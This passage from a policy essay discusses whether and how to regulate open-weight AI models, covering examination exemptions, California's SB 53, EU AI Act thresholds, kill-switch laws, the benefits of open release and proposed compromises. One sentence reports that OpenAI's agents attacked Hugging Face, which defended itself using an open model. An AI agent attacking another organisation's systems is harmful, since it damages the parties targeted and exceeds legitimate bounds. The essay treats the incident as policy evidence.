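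Exempting open models from examination makes some sense while they trail closed ones, because examiners will usually have seen the same abilities already. But open release is the one kind that nobody can reverse, so a review after an open model's abilities have jumped would come too late if its developer had already published the weights. The exemption also gives a company that wants to avoid examination a reason to publish.

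California's SB 53 has no general exemption for open models, and it counts letting other people modify or copy a model as releasing it. But its thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue exclude many open developers. American export rules generally do not cover information that is already public. The Biden-era control on model weights, which Trump scrapped, did not cover published weights either.

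The EU's AI Act excuses open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. It presumes that risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, and Kimi K2.5 falls below that at 5.8 × 10^24. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities. If it then ordered the developer to withdraw the model from the European market, the developer could take down its own copy, but copies on other people's computers would remain.

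A law that requires a "kill switch", meaning that developers must always be able to shut their models down, prevents them from publishing the weights unless it exempts copies outside the developer's control. California's vetoed SB 1047 included that exemption. A law with the exemption would allow open release but would not let anyone stop the model afterwards.

### The case against restricting open models

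Restricting open models would mean losing some of their benefits. Businesses and researchers can keep their data private by running an open model themselves, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change without warning. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replies that this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, cannot change its methods in a week as a gang can.

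The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that free models could destroy the investment that pays for frontier AI. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that customers will keep paying for frontier models if they really are much better, and that if customers switch, the frontier models were not worth their price. Someone worried about a fast takeoff might welcome lower investment anyway, since it would slow the leaders.

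The strongest objection is that one country's restrictions might achieve very little. According to an article in Just Security, shutting down American open models would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute says that Chinese laboratories already supply the world's default open models. This considerably weakens the case for an American ban, but it is a less persuasive argument against examining American models before release.

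So far the United States has not restricted the Chinese models either. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the administration was considering a rule in November 2026 that would make American companies disclose which Chinese models they use. Disclosure might embarrass a company such as Airbnb, which has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, but it would not remove any copies of the models.

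A proposal published by Tech Policy Press would keep open models legal but require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks, as closed developers would have to. The Manhattan Institute suggests that American laboratories publish capable open models on a regular schedule, each after it passes an independent risk evaluation. In return, the laboratories would get the protection from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate on security. The evaluation would come just before publication, the last point at which it could prevent an open release. But the examiners would probably see each model only after the company had begun using it internally, and a developer in China would have no reason to accept the bargain.
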